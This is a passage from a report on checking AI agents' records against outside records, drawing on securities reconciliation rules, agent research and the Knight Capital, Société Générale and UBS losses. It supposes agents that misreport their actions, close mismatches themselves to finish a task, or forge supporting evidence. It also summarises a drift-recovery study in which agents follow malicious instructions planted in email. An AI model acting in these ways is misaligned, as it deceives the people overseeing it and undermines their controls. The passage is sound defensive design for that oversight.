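Correcting one entry may not be enough, because the agent may already have acted on it. An agent that wrongly recorded R4 as paid might have emailed the customer and included the $25 in a report to the finance team. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. When a record turns out to be false, the links show which effects to check.

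El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, work backward through an agent's steps to decide how to recover. They study drift, by which they mean that an agent has departed from its task, for instance because it followed a malicious instruction in an email. An agent can drift while keeping an accurate record, but the repair problem is similar. Their system uses one small language model for all the judgments:

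1. It starts at the step where a separate detector suspects that the drift began.
2. The model decides whether the step fits the task. If not, it lists every write, meaning every change that the agent made to an outside system.
3. The system fetches the documentation for the affected apps, and the model sorts the writes into reversible and irreversible ones.
4. The system moves back one step and repeats this until several steps in a row fit the task.
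5. If it has found no writes, it returns the agent's conversation to a point before the drift and lets the agent continue. If it has found any, it sends a report to a person.

The system does not repair writes, even those it has classified as reversible; El Hamraoui and colleagues leave that to future work. The published algorithm also never examines steps after its starting point, so if the detector places that point too early, the report will omit later writes.

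The recovery tests used 40 AppWorld tasks and covered only drift without writes. A GPT-4o agent completed 35.3% of the goals without interference and none after the researchers inserted a malicious instruction. With the trained recovery model, the agent completed 27.5%, while the same recovery model without training recovered nothing. In a harder test, the malicious text remained where the agent would read it again, so the recovery model also had to write a warning. The agent then completed 35.0% of the goals, compared with 42.5% without drift.

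Current agents might resist such instructions or recover from them more easily than GPT-4o. The results suggest that tracing backward can return an agent to its task. They provide no evidence on reversing payments, and only another model assessed how well the model recognizes reversible writes.

### The cost of false alarms

Every alert starts this procedure, including those that turn out to be wrong. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's actions diverge from the outside record, and a check catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of correct actions. In 10,000 actions, 50 diverge and the check catches about 47 or 48 of them. It also raises 99 or 100 false alarms among the other 9,950. The share of alerts that are real is

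$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.95}{0.005 \times 0.95 + 0.995 \times 0.01} \approx 0.32$$

About two thirds of the alerts are false, even though the check sounds accurate. If the harness resent a payment without a key after every alert, it would create roughly two duplicates for each payment it repaired. People who receive mostly false alarms may also stop reading them, and ignored alerts have contributed to large losses at trading firms.

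Catching more divergences would barely change the share of alerts that are real. Even if the check caught all 50, only 33% of its alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of correct actions would raise that share to 83%. If most false alarms come from refunds that have not posted yet, a second check might achieve much of this reduction, but only if the harness waits long enough for them to post. The harness can pause the affected item in the meantime, which is far less disruptive than stopping the agent at every alert.

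### How well break handling transfers to agents

Ageing and difference accounts work for agents' records too. A company can list every unresolved break with its amount, date and owner, and a few lines of code can escalate each one when its deadline passes. The deadlines should usually be in hours, because an agent can take many more actions in a day and the safest repair is to retry with the original idempotency key, which may expire after 24 hours.

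An agent has no capital of its own, so capital charges need a substitute. One possibility is to reduce the agent's spending limit or permissions in steps as a break gets older. This is an inference from the SEC's rule, not an established practice for agents, and the times and limits below are only an illustration.

| Age of the break | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 hour | Everything except work that depends on the disputed item |
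| 1 to 4 hours | Make payments up to half its usual daily limit |
| 4 to 24 hours | Make payments only with a person's approval |
| More than 24 hours | Read data but change nothing |

The response to a mismatch should depend partly on its size, so that a small one doesn't shut down a large operation. Restricting what the agent can do would limit further damage whether or not the agent responds to incentives, and it would give the people who rely on the agent a reason to resolve the mismatch. But if the agent could mark mismatches as resolved itself, it might do so just to finish its task.

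Agents will often find it harder than brokers do to get help from the other party. Under Rule 4522, both institutions are expected to resolve a difference, whereas a shop or booking site may have no duty to investigate an agent's missing order. Many services also lack the functions needed to help. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that most outside systems were built for people who send few, deliberate requests, and that these systems need redesigning for agents. Its proposals include writes that take effect only after confirmation, and a shared identifier that would let a service reverse everything belonging to one task.

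Until such functions are common, companies should find out what a service offers before they connect an agent to it. If the service has no keys, no reliable way to look up results and nobody to ask, the agent should handle only amounts that the company can afford to lose.

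## How often to check

An agent keeps acting on any false entries in its record until someone checks that record against an outside one. Frequent checks limit the damage, but each one uses resources, and a check made too early can show an error where there is none. Securities rules set a minimum frequency, which depends largely on how much a firm trades and how often it can get an outside record.

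### Intervals at securities firms

| What the firm checks | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| Its own count of securities, under SEC Rule 17a-13 | Once a quarter |
| Statements from depositories and custodians, under FINRA's Rule 4522 | Once a month |
| Up to 50 swaps with another dealer | Once a quarter |
| More than 50 but fewer than 500 swaps | Once a week |
| 500 or more swaps | Every business day |

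A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments over time. The thresholds in the last three rows come from a rule in the eCFR. Rule 4522 has no such thresholds, but FINRA tells brokers that they may need more frequent statements when their volume of activity is higher. Many firms reconcile cash and positions every business day anyway.

Comparing records more often than the outside record arrives is of little use. Some private funds cannot supply monthly statements, so FINRA (2026) proposed letting brokers reconcile those holdings quarterly, and Rule 4522 now allows it. SEC staff had already given one broker some relief for funds that report an investor's share as a balance rather than as a number of units. As conditions of that relief, the broker must keep a record of each fund's reporting schedule, ask about any deviation from it, reconcile within five business days of receiving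 a statement, and show customers the date of the last reported value.

At the other extreme, EU rules require algorithmic trading firms to compare their own logs with information from trading venues and brokers, in real time if those parties supply it in real time. According to ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets regulator, this ensures that the firms' risk controls use reliable information.

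Rule 17a-13, as published by FINRA, also lets a broker count its securities in rotation instead of all on the same day, as long as the count covers the whole list within a quarter and two to four months pass between counts of the same security. A broker with 1,260 securities could count 20 each business day and finish in a quarter of 63 business days.

Rotation spreads out the work and can reveal widespread errors early. If a faulty program has misstated 10% of the positions, a random sample of 20 will include at least one error about 88% of the time. An error in a single security won't be found until that security is checked. Because a shortage can also be moved between counts, rotation suits records that the agent cannot rearrange.

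### How long an error can last

Suppose a company compares the agent's record with an outside record every $T$ hours. Each comparison covers everything up to a cut-off time, and the outside record for that time is complete $L$ hours later. A divergence that starts at a random moment waits between 0 and $T$ hours for the next cut-off, and then another $L$ hours for the comparison:

$$\text{average duration} = \frac{T}{2} + L \qquad \text{maximum duration} = T + L$$

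The table applies this to an agent that takes 600 actions an hour, with an outside record that is complete after 30 minutes.

| Check | Checks per day | Average duration | Actions taken meanwhile, on average | Actions taken meanwhile, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 | 12.5 hours | 7,500 | 14,700 |
| Hourly | 24 | 1 hour | 600 | 900 |
| Every action | 14,400 | 30 minutes | About 300 | About 300 |

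Moving from daily to hourly checks reduces the average exposure by 92%. Checking every action only halves the remaining exposure, because the agent still takes 300 actions before the outside record updates. At that point, a faster record would help more than extra checks. Some of the actions counted won't depend on the false entry, so these figures are upper limits on how many it could affect.

The formula assumes that the check always detects a divergence. If each check has only an independent 50% chance of detecting it, the average duration rises by $T$. For the daily check, this brings the average to 36.5 hours, or 21,900 actions. Some divergences are invisible to a particular check, however often it runs.

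### Reading the outside record too early

A comparison that ignores $L$ will report errors that don't exist. In the example above, up to 300 recent actions may be missing from the outside record at any moment, even if the agent did everything correctly. An hourly check that included them could raise 7,200 false breaks a day, while a daily check would raise at most 300. Checking more often makes the problem worse unless the comparison leaves out actions less than 30 minutes old.

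Li separates two causes of delay. A request may take up to $\Delta$ to take effect, and the service's listing may then take another $\lambda$ to show it. For an action sent at time $t_0$, the earliest safe time to conclude that it is missing is

$$t = t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$$

In Li's simulated services, the "Sent" folder lagged by two minutes and one social platform's list of posts by three. When a reply was lost and the agent checked the listing before retrying, it duplicated the action in 13.4% of runs with a lagging listing and 0.8% with an up-to-date one. Waiting for less than the full delay gains little. In the tests with a fixed 90-second delay, a two-minute wait almost always avoided both duplicates and omissions, but a one-minute wait did so in only 43% of runs.

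Until then, a check that finds nothing should leave the action marked "unknown". The checker in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* can return "unknown", in which case the software waits and checks again instead of repeating the action.

### Checking a random sample

When people have to check a random sample, the earlier formula for the chance of finding an error also gives the sample size. If a share $p$ of actions have a fault, keeping the chance of missing them all at or below $\alpha$ takes a sample of

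$$n \geq \frac{\ln(\alpha)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

If a fault affects 1% of actions and a company wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, then $p = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so $n$ must be at least 299. If the agent takes 600 actions an hour and the company checks a random tenth of them, it would reach that number in about five hours. By then, the fault would have affected about 30 actions. That may be acceptable if each is a $5 overpayment, since someone can fix the fault once it shows up in the sample.

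The same sample would probably miss a single large error. If one of the day's 14,400 actions is a mistaken $50,000 payment, a sample of 299 has a 2% chance of including it. The company would have to check 95% of the actions to have a 95% chance of finding it. It is better to check every payment above some amount and sample the rest.

### Choosing which facts to check

An agent may also need to check facts in the middle of a task, when each check uses a step that could have advanced the work. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, tested how best to use a limited number of such checks, which they call probes. They built three simulated worlds:

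- ObjectStateWorld has rooms, locks and objects that can move.
- GraphNavWorld has a network of routes that can open or close.
- ToolDAGWorld has software tools that work only if other tools are already active.

The agent keeps a table of facts about its world, some of which change without notice. At each step it can either act or ask about one fact, and the answer is always correct. In the main experiments, the agent had 30 steps and could use up to 7 of them to ask.

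| Policy | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| No-Probe | Nothing |
| Random-Probe | Facts chosen at random |
| Periodic-Probe | Facts on a fixed schedule |
| Self-Uncertainty | Facts about which the model reports low confidence |
| EnvProbe-Simple | The fact with the highest score |
| EnvProbe-Judge | The same, but a second model can overrule the choice |
| Oracle-Probe | A fact that the test software knows is wrong |

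The score for fact $i$ is the sum of four numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\rho_i = c_i + s_i + u_i + d_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the fact's importance to the task, $s_i$ is the model's estimate of how long the fact has gone unchecked, $u_i$ is the model's stated uncertainty, and $d_i$ is how directly the next action depends on the fact. EnvProbe-Simple probes the highest-scoring fact if its score is at least 1.5 and the agent has probes left.

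In the tool world, 43.1% of the facts in the agent's table were correct at the end when it used EnvProbe-Simple, compared with 31.3% when it checked on a schedule. In the other two worlds combined, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. More probes did not reliably make the table more accurate, and which facts the agent probed mattered a great deal. A version that used only importance and dependence reached 49.1% in the tool world.

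The model's confidence was unreliable. By the main estimate, about 92% of the beliefs it held with at least 70% confidence were wrong. Dropping uncertainty from the score while keeping the other three terms raised accuracy in the tool world to 48.8%. But the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2% because the agent used too many steps for checking.

The results for the two spatial worlds are harder to interpret. Song and Cai report an accuracy of 0.387 for Self-Uncertainty in one comparison and 0.307 in another, and accuracy with no probes, 0.352, is higher than with EnvProbe-Simple. The agent also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and today's models would probably keep a more accurate table. If the harness can run the checks itself, they take none of the agent's steps, so the competition between checking and acting matters less.

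A fact's importance also depends on what the agent is about to do with it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored shipping address, which an agent might use unchecked for printed documents but should confirm before sending something valuable.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shipping address is out of date, cancelling the shipment costs $20, and a reliable check costs $1. Sending $5 documents without checking has an expected loss of 50 cents, so the check isn't worth it. For a $2,000 item, the expected loss without a check is $200. If the company checks first, its expected cost is $3, which is $1 for the check plus a 10% chance of paying $20 to cancel. If the check cost $25, cancelling without checking would be cheaper.

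An unreliable check becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If the check is right 95% of the time, an address it confirms still has about a 0.6% chance of being wrong. For items worth more than $3,440, the expected loss from that risk is more than the cost of cancelling, so the agent should decline or find better evidence.

Wang and colleagues built a gate that makes such calculations and tested it with newer models. With one Qwen3.5 model on simulated phone tasks, harmful actions went ahead in 67% of cases without checks, 49% with an adapted EnvProbe-Simple, and none with the gate. The gate also used 40% fewer resources on checks than EnvProbe-Simple. But it let an action go ahead in only 44% of cases, compared with 87% for EnvProbe-Simple, so some of the reduction in harm came from allowing fewer actions. On AppWorld, a simpler version of the gate reduced harmful actions from 19% to 8%,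 and the share of tasks completed fell from 35.5% to 28%.

### Before the action, straight after it, or in a periodic sweep

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) calls for different controls for different types of risk. It requires algorithmic traders to have controls before an order, alerts during trading and reconciliation afterwards. A company can choose between similar controls for an agent by comparing their costs.

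Let $q$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $V$ the part of the loss that nobody can reverse, and $h$ the further harm for each hour that the error stands. The cost of checking one action is $k_1$ beforehand, $k_2$ straight afterwards and $k_3$ as part of a sweep. "Straight afterwards" means as soon as the outside record is complete. If each check catches the error, the expected costs per action are:

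| Timing | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Before the action becomes final | $k_1$ |
| Straight after it | $k_2 + q(V + hL)$ |
| In a sweep every $T$ hours | $k_3 + q\left(V + h\left(\frac{T}{2} + L\right)\right)$ |

This gives a simple rule:

1. Check beforehand if the extra cost of doing so is less than $q(V + hL)$. This favours actions that are valuable, hard to reverse or slow to appear in the outside record.
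2. Otherwise, check straight afterwards if the extra cost compared with a sweep is less than $qhT/2$. This favours reversible actions on which other work depends.
3. Leave the rest to the sweep.

The next table uses invented figures. It assumes that one action in 1,000 is wrong, the outside record takes 30 minutes, and the sweep runs daily. Checking an action costs 50 cents before it happens, 1 cent straight afterwards and 0.1 cents in the sweep.

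| Action | $V$ | $h$ | Before | Straight after | Sweep | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible $20,000 transfer | $20,000 | $0 | $0.50 | $20.01 | $20.00 | Before |
| Hotel booking with free cancellation, on which other bookings depend | $0 | $10 | $0.50 | $0.015 | $0.126 | Straight after |
| Label on a support ticket | $0 | $0.05 | $0.50 | $0.010 | $0.002 | Sweep |

Checking beforehand can mean holding a change for comparison, as EffectMatch does, or testing the facts behind the change. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that looks for evidence against each action that would change something, and takes the action only if it passes this test. On a simulated shopping site, this agent scored 12.7 percentage points higher than the same agent without the check.

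A check before a large payment cannot show whether the transfer later arrived, or arrived twice, so large payments need a second check afterwards. The sweep should cover every action because it can also find changes nobody expected.

Some checks should run after particular events instead of at fixed intervals. The agent in *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) checks its situation when it takes up a new goal, after a failure and after a significant change in its surroundings, but not between routine steps. A harness could add a check after a crash or a compaction, when the agent is most likely to have lost part of its record.

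### How well checking intervals transfer to agents

The principle of checking more often when there is more activity, and checking the most consequential items first, carries over well to agents, but the calendar intervals don't. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour around the clock would take about 1.3 million in a quarter, and even with daily checks, thousands of actions would accumulate between checks.

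A company should start from the number of actions, $N$, that it is willing to have an agent take after an error begins. If the agent takes $r$ actions an hour, the longest acceptable interval is

$$T = \frac{N}{r} - L$$

If the limit is 500 actions, the agent takes 600 an hour, and the delay is 30 minutes, the interval is 20 minutes. The same formula works for spending if $N$ is an amount in dollars and $r$ is dollars spent per hour.

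No checking schedule can meet a limit of 200 actions, because the agent reaches that limit in 20 minutes and the outside record takes 30. The company would have to slow the agent to fewer than 400 actions an hour, find a faster outside record, or hold risky actions until it has checked them.

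## Reconciliation failures at Knight Capital, Société Générale and UBS

Frequent checks do little good if nobody acts on the results. Knight Capital, Société Générale and UBS each suffered a large trading loss after their own controls showed signs of trouble.

| Firm | Loss | Discovery | What built up the positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | €4.9 billion | January 2008 | A trader |
| UBS | $2.3 billion | September 2011 | A trader |
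| Knight Capital | More than $460 million | August 2012 | A faulty order router |

Investigators later worked out which controls had raised alerts, who saw the alerts and what those people did next. Their reports are good evidence of how checks fail, but not of how often, because investigators seldom examine a firm that catches an error early.

### How Knight's order router lost count

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong with SMARS, the software that sent Knight's orders to the market. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

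SMARS took each customer's order, called the parent order, and split it into smaller child orders for exchanges and other trading venues. To stop at the right moment, such a router has to keep to a simple rule:

$$F + O \leq Q$$

Here $Q$ is the number of shares the customer ordered, $F$ is the number already traded and $O$ is the number in open child orders. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys 100 at a time, it should stop after ten purchases. A router that never updates $F$ treats the whole order as unfilled after every purchase and keeps buying.

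Knight's router reached that state in four steps:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the feature that counted filled shares to an earlier point in SMARS. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.
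4. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not send this information to SMARS. SMARS therefore traded using a false record while Knight had a correct one elsewhere in its system.

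While processing 212 small customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 19,000 for each customer order, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The comparison would not have needed an outside record, because Knight had both sets of orders.

### The warnings that nobody used

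At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff about a SMARS error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. They concerned orders other than the 212 but had the same cause. Knight had not set up the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that making them part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the incident. Having a second person check the installation could also have prevented it.

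Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks kept using test data on Monday morning after a weekend disaster recovery test. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

### A limit that was not connected to anything

The surplus trades went into a holding account called the 33 Account, which contained several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. It was in effect partly a difference account, but nothing forced anyone to clear it before the positions became dangerous.

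The account had a gross position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. Knight also had no such control for the firm as a whole. Its main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions only after trades had executed. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not show the limits, so the people watching it had to remember them. It also lagged during heavy trading, which made its figures inaccurate.

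Knight could have built an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies. The gap seems to have persisted because of how Knight reviewed its controls in 2011. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started on those servers as well.

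Knight ended with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Together these were more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at $2 million would have prevented almost all of the loss, although it might also have interrupted legitimate trading on busy days.

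The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading and left Knight short of the capital that brokers must hold. The trading also affected other investors, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading in them. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market.

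### The same failure in an agent

Suppose an agent works through a list of approved refunds, and a software update breaks the code that marks them as paid.

| Stage | Knight | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A customer orders a fixed number of shares | The company approves one $25 refund |
| The action takes effect | Trading venues fill the child orders | The processor pays the refund |
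| The record is not updated | SMARS does not count the filled shares | The agent's ledger still shows the refund as due |
| The truth is available elsewhere | Another part of the system registers a full order | The processor's list shows the payment |
| The action repeats | SMARS sends more child orders | The agent pays the refund again |
| Breaks pile up | Surplus trades enter the 33 Account | Surplus payments enter a list of unmatched items |
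| Nothing intervenes | The limit cannot block orders | The unmatched list cannot block payments |

An agent could do better than SMARS by looking up each payment before making it, as frontier models nearly always did in Li's tests after a lost reply. But no reply is missing here, so the refund looks like any other that is due, and the agent has little reason to suspect that its list is wrong.

A single agent is also much slower than SMARS, which made about 1,500 trades a second. At 600 actions an hour, the agent would make 450 unwanted refunds in 45 minutes, costing $11,250. The damage could be far greater if the agent sent large transfers or if hundreds of agents shared the faulty ledger.

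Idempotency keys built from the refund number would stop the duplicate refunds, but they would not have stopped Knight's excess orders, because each child order was new and a router may properly send many of them for one customer. An agent that pays an invoice in instalments has the same problem. For this kind of work, the harness should enforce $F + O \leq Q$ itself, with $Q$ as the approved amount and $F$ taken from the processor's records. $O$ should include any payment whose outcome is indeterminate. Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not count open orders.

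### Société Générale: 74 alerts and one phone call

In January 2008, Société Générale found that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up enormous unauthorized positions in stock index futures, contracts to buy or sell an index at a set price on a later date. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, lists 74 alerts about his trades since mid-2006. The inspectors linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10.

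| Control | Alerts | How staff dealt with them |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits | 25 | Blamed recurring errors in recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Comparison of trading and accounting results | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones |
| Comparison of trading and settlement records | 10 | Did not verify his explanations |
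| Review of account balances | 7 | Checked only that internal management data explained the balances |
| Checks on the details of new trades | 6 | Did not verify his explanations |
| Reconciliation between companies in the group | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Five other controls | 8 | Closed seven without establishing the cause; one led to the discovery |

The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had not followed the procedures for these controls. The procedures required staff to resolve a difference but did not explicitly require them to check whether Kerviel's explanation was true. Once he had corrected or cancelled an entry, the difference disappeared and their task was complete. PwC (2008), which reviewed the controls for a committee of the bank's board, also found that staff had confused resolving discrepancies with checking the explanations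 for them.

The number of transactions had also doubled in a year, and the department that processed them was short of staff. When employees did report two of the anomalies to Kerviel's managers, in April and May 2007, the managers did not react to his inconsistent explanations.

The French banking regulator fined Société Générale €4 million and reached conclusions similar to those of the bank's own investigation (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). It found that control staff gave priority to clearing anomalies, and that the bank had no way of noticing when a single trader caused a large number of them. The trading assistants worked for a separate department, but in practice they lacked the necessary independence from the traders.

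The final alert shows what eventually worked:

| Date in January 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | A risk report shows a very large exposure to one counterparty, from eight of Kerviel's trades |
| 8 | Staff ask Kerviel about it. One of them later admits not having understood the answer |
| 9 | Kerviel cancels the trades |
| 10 | The exposure disappears from the report, and staff close the alert |
| 15 | A calculation of the bank's required capital uses data from January 8, which still includes the trades |
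| 15 to 18 | Staff question Kerviel repeatedly, and he names a different counterparty |
| 19 | The bank contacts that counterparty and learns that the deal is fictitious |

The risk report was updated each day, so cancelling the trades removed the evidence, but the capital calculation used an older copy of the data. Without it, the bank might have taken longer to find the problem. Kerviel built his last position, worth €49 billion, between January 2 and January 18. If the bank had contacted the counterparty on January 8, it would probably have exposed the position before it reached full size.

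#### Limits and totals that hid the problem

Kerviel's desk had a risk limit of €125 million on its net position. The desk manager checked it properly but saw nothing wrong, because fictitious trades in the bank's records offset the real ones. The CECEI and Commission bancaire accepted that net limits can be suitable for monitoring market risk, but pointed out that such limits cannot reveal very large individual trades. The bank had set no limit on the desk's gross positions.

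Better evidence came in a daily statement from the company that cleared the bank's trades on the futures exchange. The statement listed the deposit required for each account, and one of those accounts was used only by Kerviel's main trading portfolio. That portfolio required about a quarter of the bank's net deposits with the company from April 2007 on, and up to 60% in early November. But the staff who received the statement only had to make sure the total was covered. They never analyzed the figures for individual accounts and did not know whose account this one was.

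### UBS: a break that staff escalated and still misjudged

UBS reviewed its controls in 2008, after the Société Générale fraud. The review found that control staff did not challenge traders readily enough, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) in which the FSA, then the UK's financial regulator, fined the bank £29.7 million. In December 2010, UBS concluded that communication and training had solved the problem. Nine months later, it discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a London trader later convicted of fraud, had lost $2.3 billion.

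UBS had limits, reconciliations and automatic alerts. Adoboli's desk could hold a net position of up to $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. It exceeded its limits four times between June 23 and July 15, 2011. The Swiss regulator FINMA's summary of its investigation, *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), describes one case in which Adoboli made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million. His manager congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission.

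The reconciliations also found many breaks, with unexplained amounts that sometimes exceeded $1 billion. One break even went through the kind of dated escalation that ageing rules encourage:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| End of July | The monthly reconciliation shows a break of 209 million Swiss francs |
| August 11 | The reconciliation closes with the break still open |
| August 19 | Staff escalate it to senior people in the trading division |
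| August 24 | They formally ask Adoboli for an explanation. A risk committee then decides that no money is at risk |
| August 31 | Adoboli clears the break |
| September 14 | UBS discovers the $2.3 billion loss |

The escalation brought the break to more senior people, but they still relied on an explanation from the person whose trades had caused it.

The FSA and FINMA give several reasons why staff accepted Adoboli's word. The department that ran the reconciliations saw its job as helping traders clear breaks. Its junior staff expected many breaks from this desk, so another did not seem unusual. The controllers knew too little about the trading to challenge it. In August alone, Adoboli asked the finance staff to temporarily leave $1.6 billion of profits and losses out of the desk's results. A junior controller did not adequately challenge this or report it to a superior.

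Some alerts never reached anyone who could use them. Reports of cancelled, amended and late fund trades went to the desk's previous supervisor. The equivalent report for futures did not work until August 26, and after that it went only to the desk's own traders. FINMA adds that UBS failed to produce another important control report for several months and nobody noticed. A company that checks agents can easily miss a failure in the same way, because a check that has stopped running produces the same empty list as one that finds nothing. Each run should therefore report how many items it compared, even when they all match.

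### How the lessons apply to agents

Kerviel and Adoboli misled their employers, while SMARS was software and had no intentions. An agent may resemble SMARS and repeat a payment because its record is wrong, or it may resemble the traders and misreport what it has done. Most of the lessons apply to both cases, but not always for the same reason.

#### A break has to be able to stop the agent

Knight's staff watched the positions grow, and UBS's managers knew that the desk had exceeded its limits, but the trading continued. Similarly, if a company only displays an agent's reconciliation breaks on a screen, the agent can keep acting despite them.

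An agent that errs honestly will continue making payments because it is following its record, and one that misreports may have a reason to continue. In either case, the harness should block further payments once the breaks pass a set amount, which should be high enough that ordinary false alarms do not trigger the block. The agent should not be able to remove the block. Staff should also stop the payments before attempting a repair. Knight attempted the repair first, which made its losses worse.

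#### The agent's explanation does not close a break

An agent's explanation of a break can suggest where to look, but it is weak evidence that the break is harmless. Even an honest agent will usually base its explanation on the same record that caused the break. Lobstar Wilde, for example, could have explained its 52 million tokens as the ones it had just bought.

The rule matters even more for an agent that misreports, because an agent can produce a convincing document in seconds. Société Générale's inspectors found seven forged emails that Kerviel had used to support his answers. As in the Madoff case, asking an independent party for evidence would have been far more useful than asking Kerviel again.

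A break should also stay open even if it disappears from the latest report. The harness should save a dated copy of both records when it finds a break, and someone should close the break only after explaining why the saved records differ.

#### Net totals can hide large gross amounts

Let $d_i$ be the difference on item $i$, positive if the agent did too much and negative if it did too little. The total can be net or gross:

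$$\text{net} = \left|\sum_i d_i\right| \qquad \text{gross} = \sum_i |d_i|$$

Knight's long and short positions came to $6.65 billion gross but only $350 million net. In the earlier example of one duplicate refund and one missing refund, the gross figure is $50 and the net is zero.

Honest errors can offset each other by chance, so a company should use gross totals even if it trusts the agent. An agent that misreports might add false entries until the net total looks right. Those entries increase the gross total in its own ledger, so a gross limit might have drawn attention to Kerviel's desk. A gross limit will not catch an agent that leaves actions out of the ledger.

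#### Unexplained items need a limit of their own

A limit on the unmatched list is probably one of the most effective controls against honest errors, because the surplus actions accumulate there. Suppose a company sets its harness to stop the refund agent when unmatched payments reach $500. If a fault makes the agent issue 20 duplicate refunds of $25 in two minutes, the harness stops it as soon as the processor's list shows them. The company should keep a separate list for each agent or task so that staff can see where a growing total comes from, which Knight's staff could not do with the 33 Account.

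The limit is weaker against an agent that misreports, because the total may never reach $500 if the agent can explain items away. The company should also count all of each agent's breaks, including closed ones. Société Générale closed Kerviel's alerts one at a time, and counting them all would have made him stand out much sooner.
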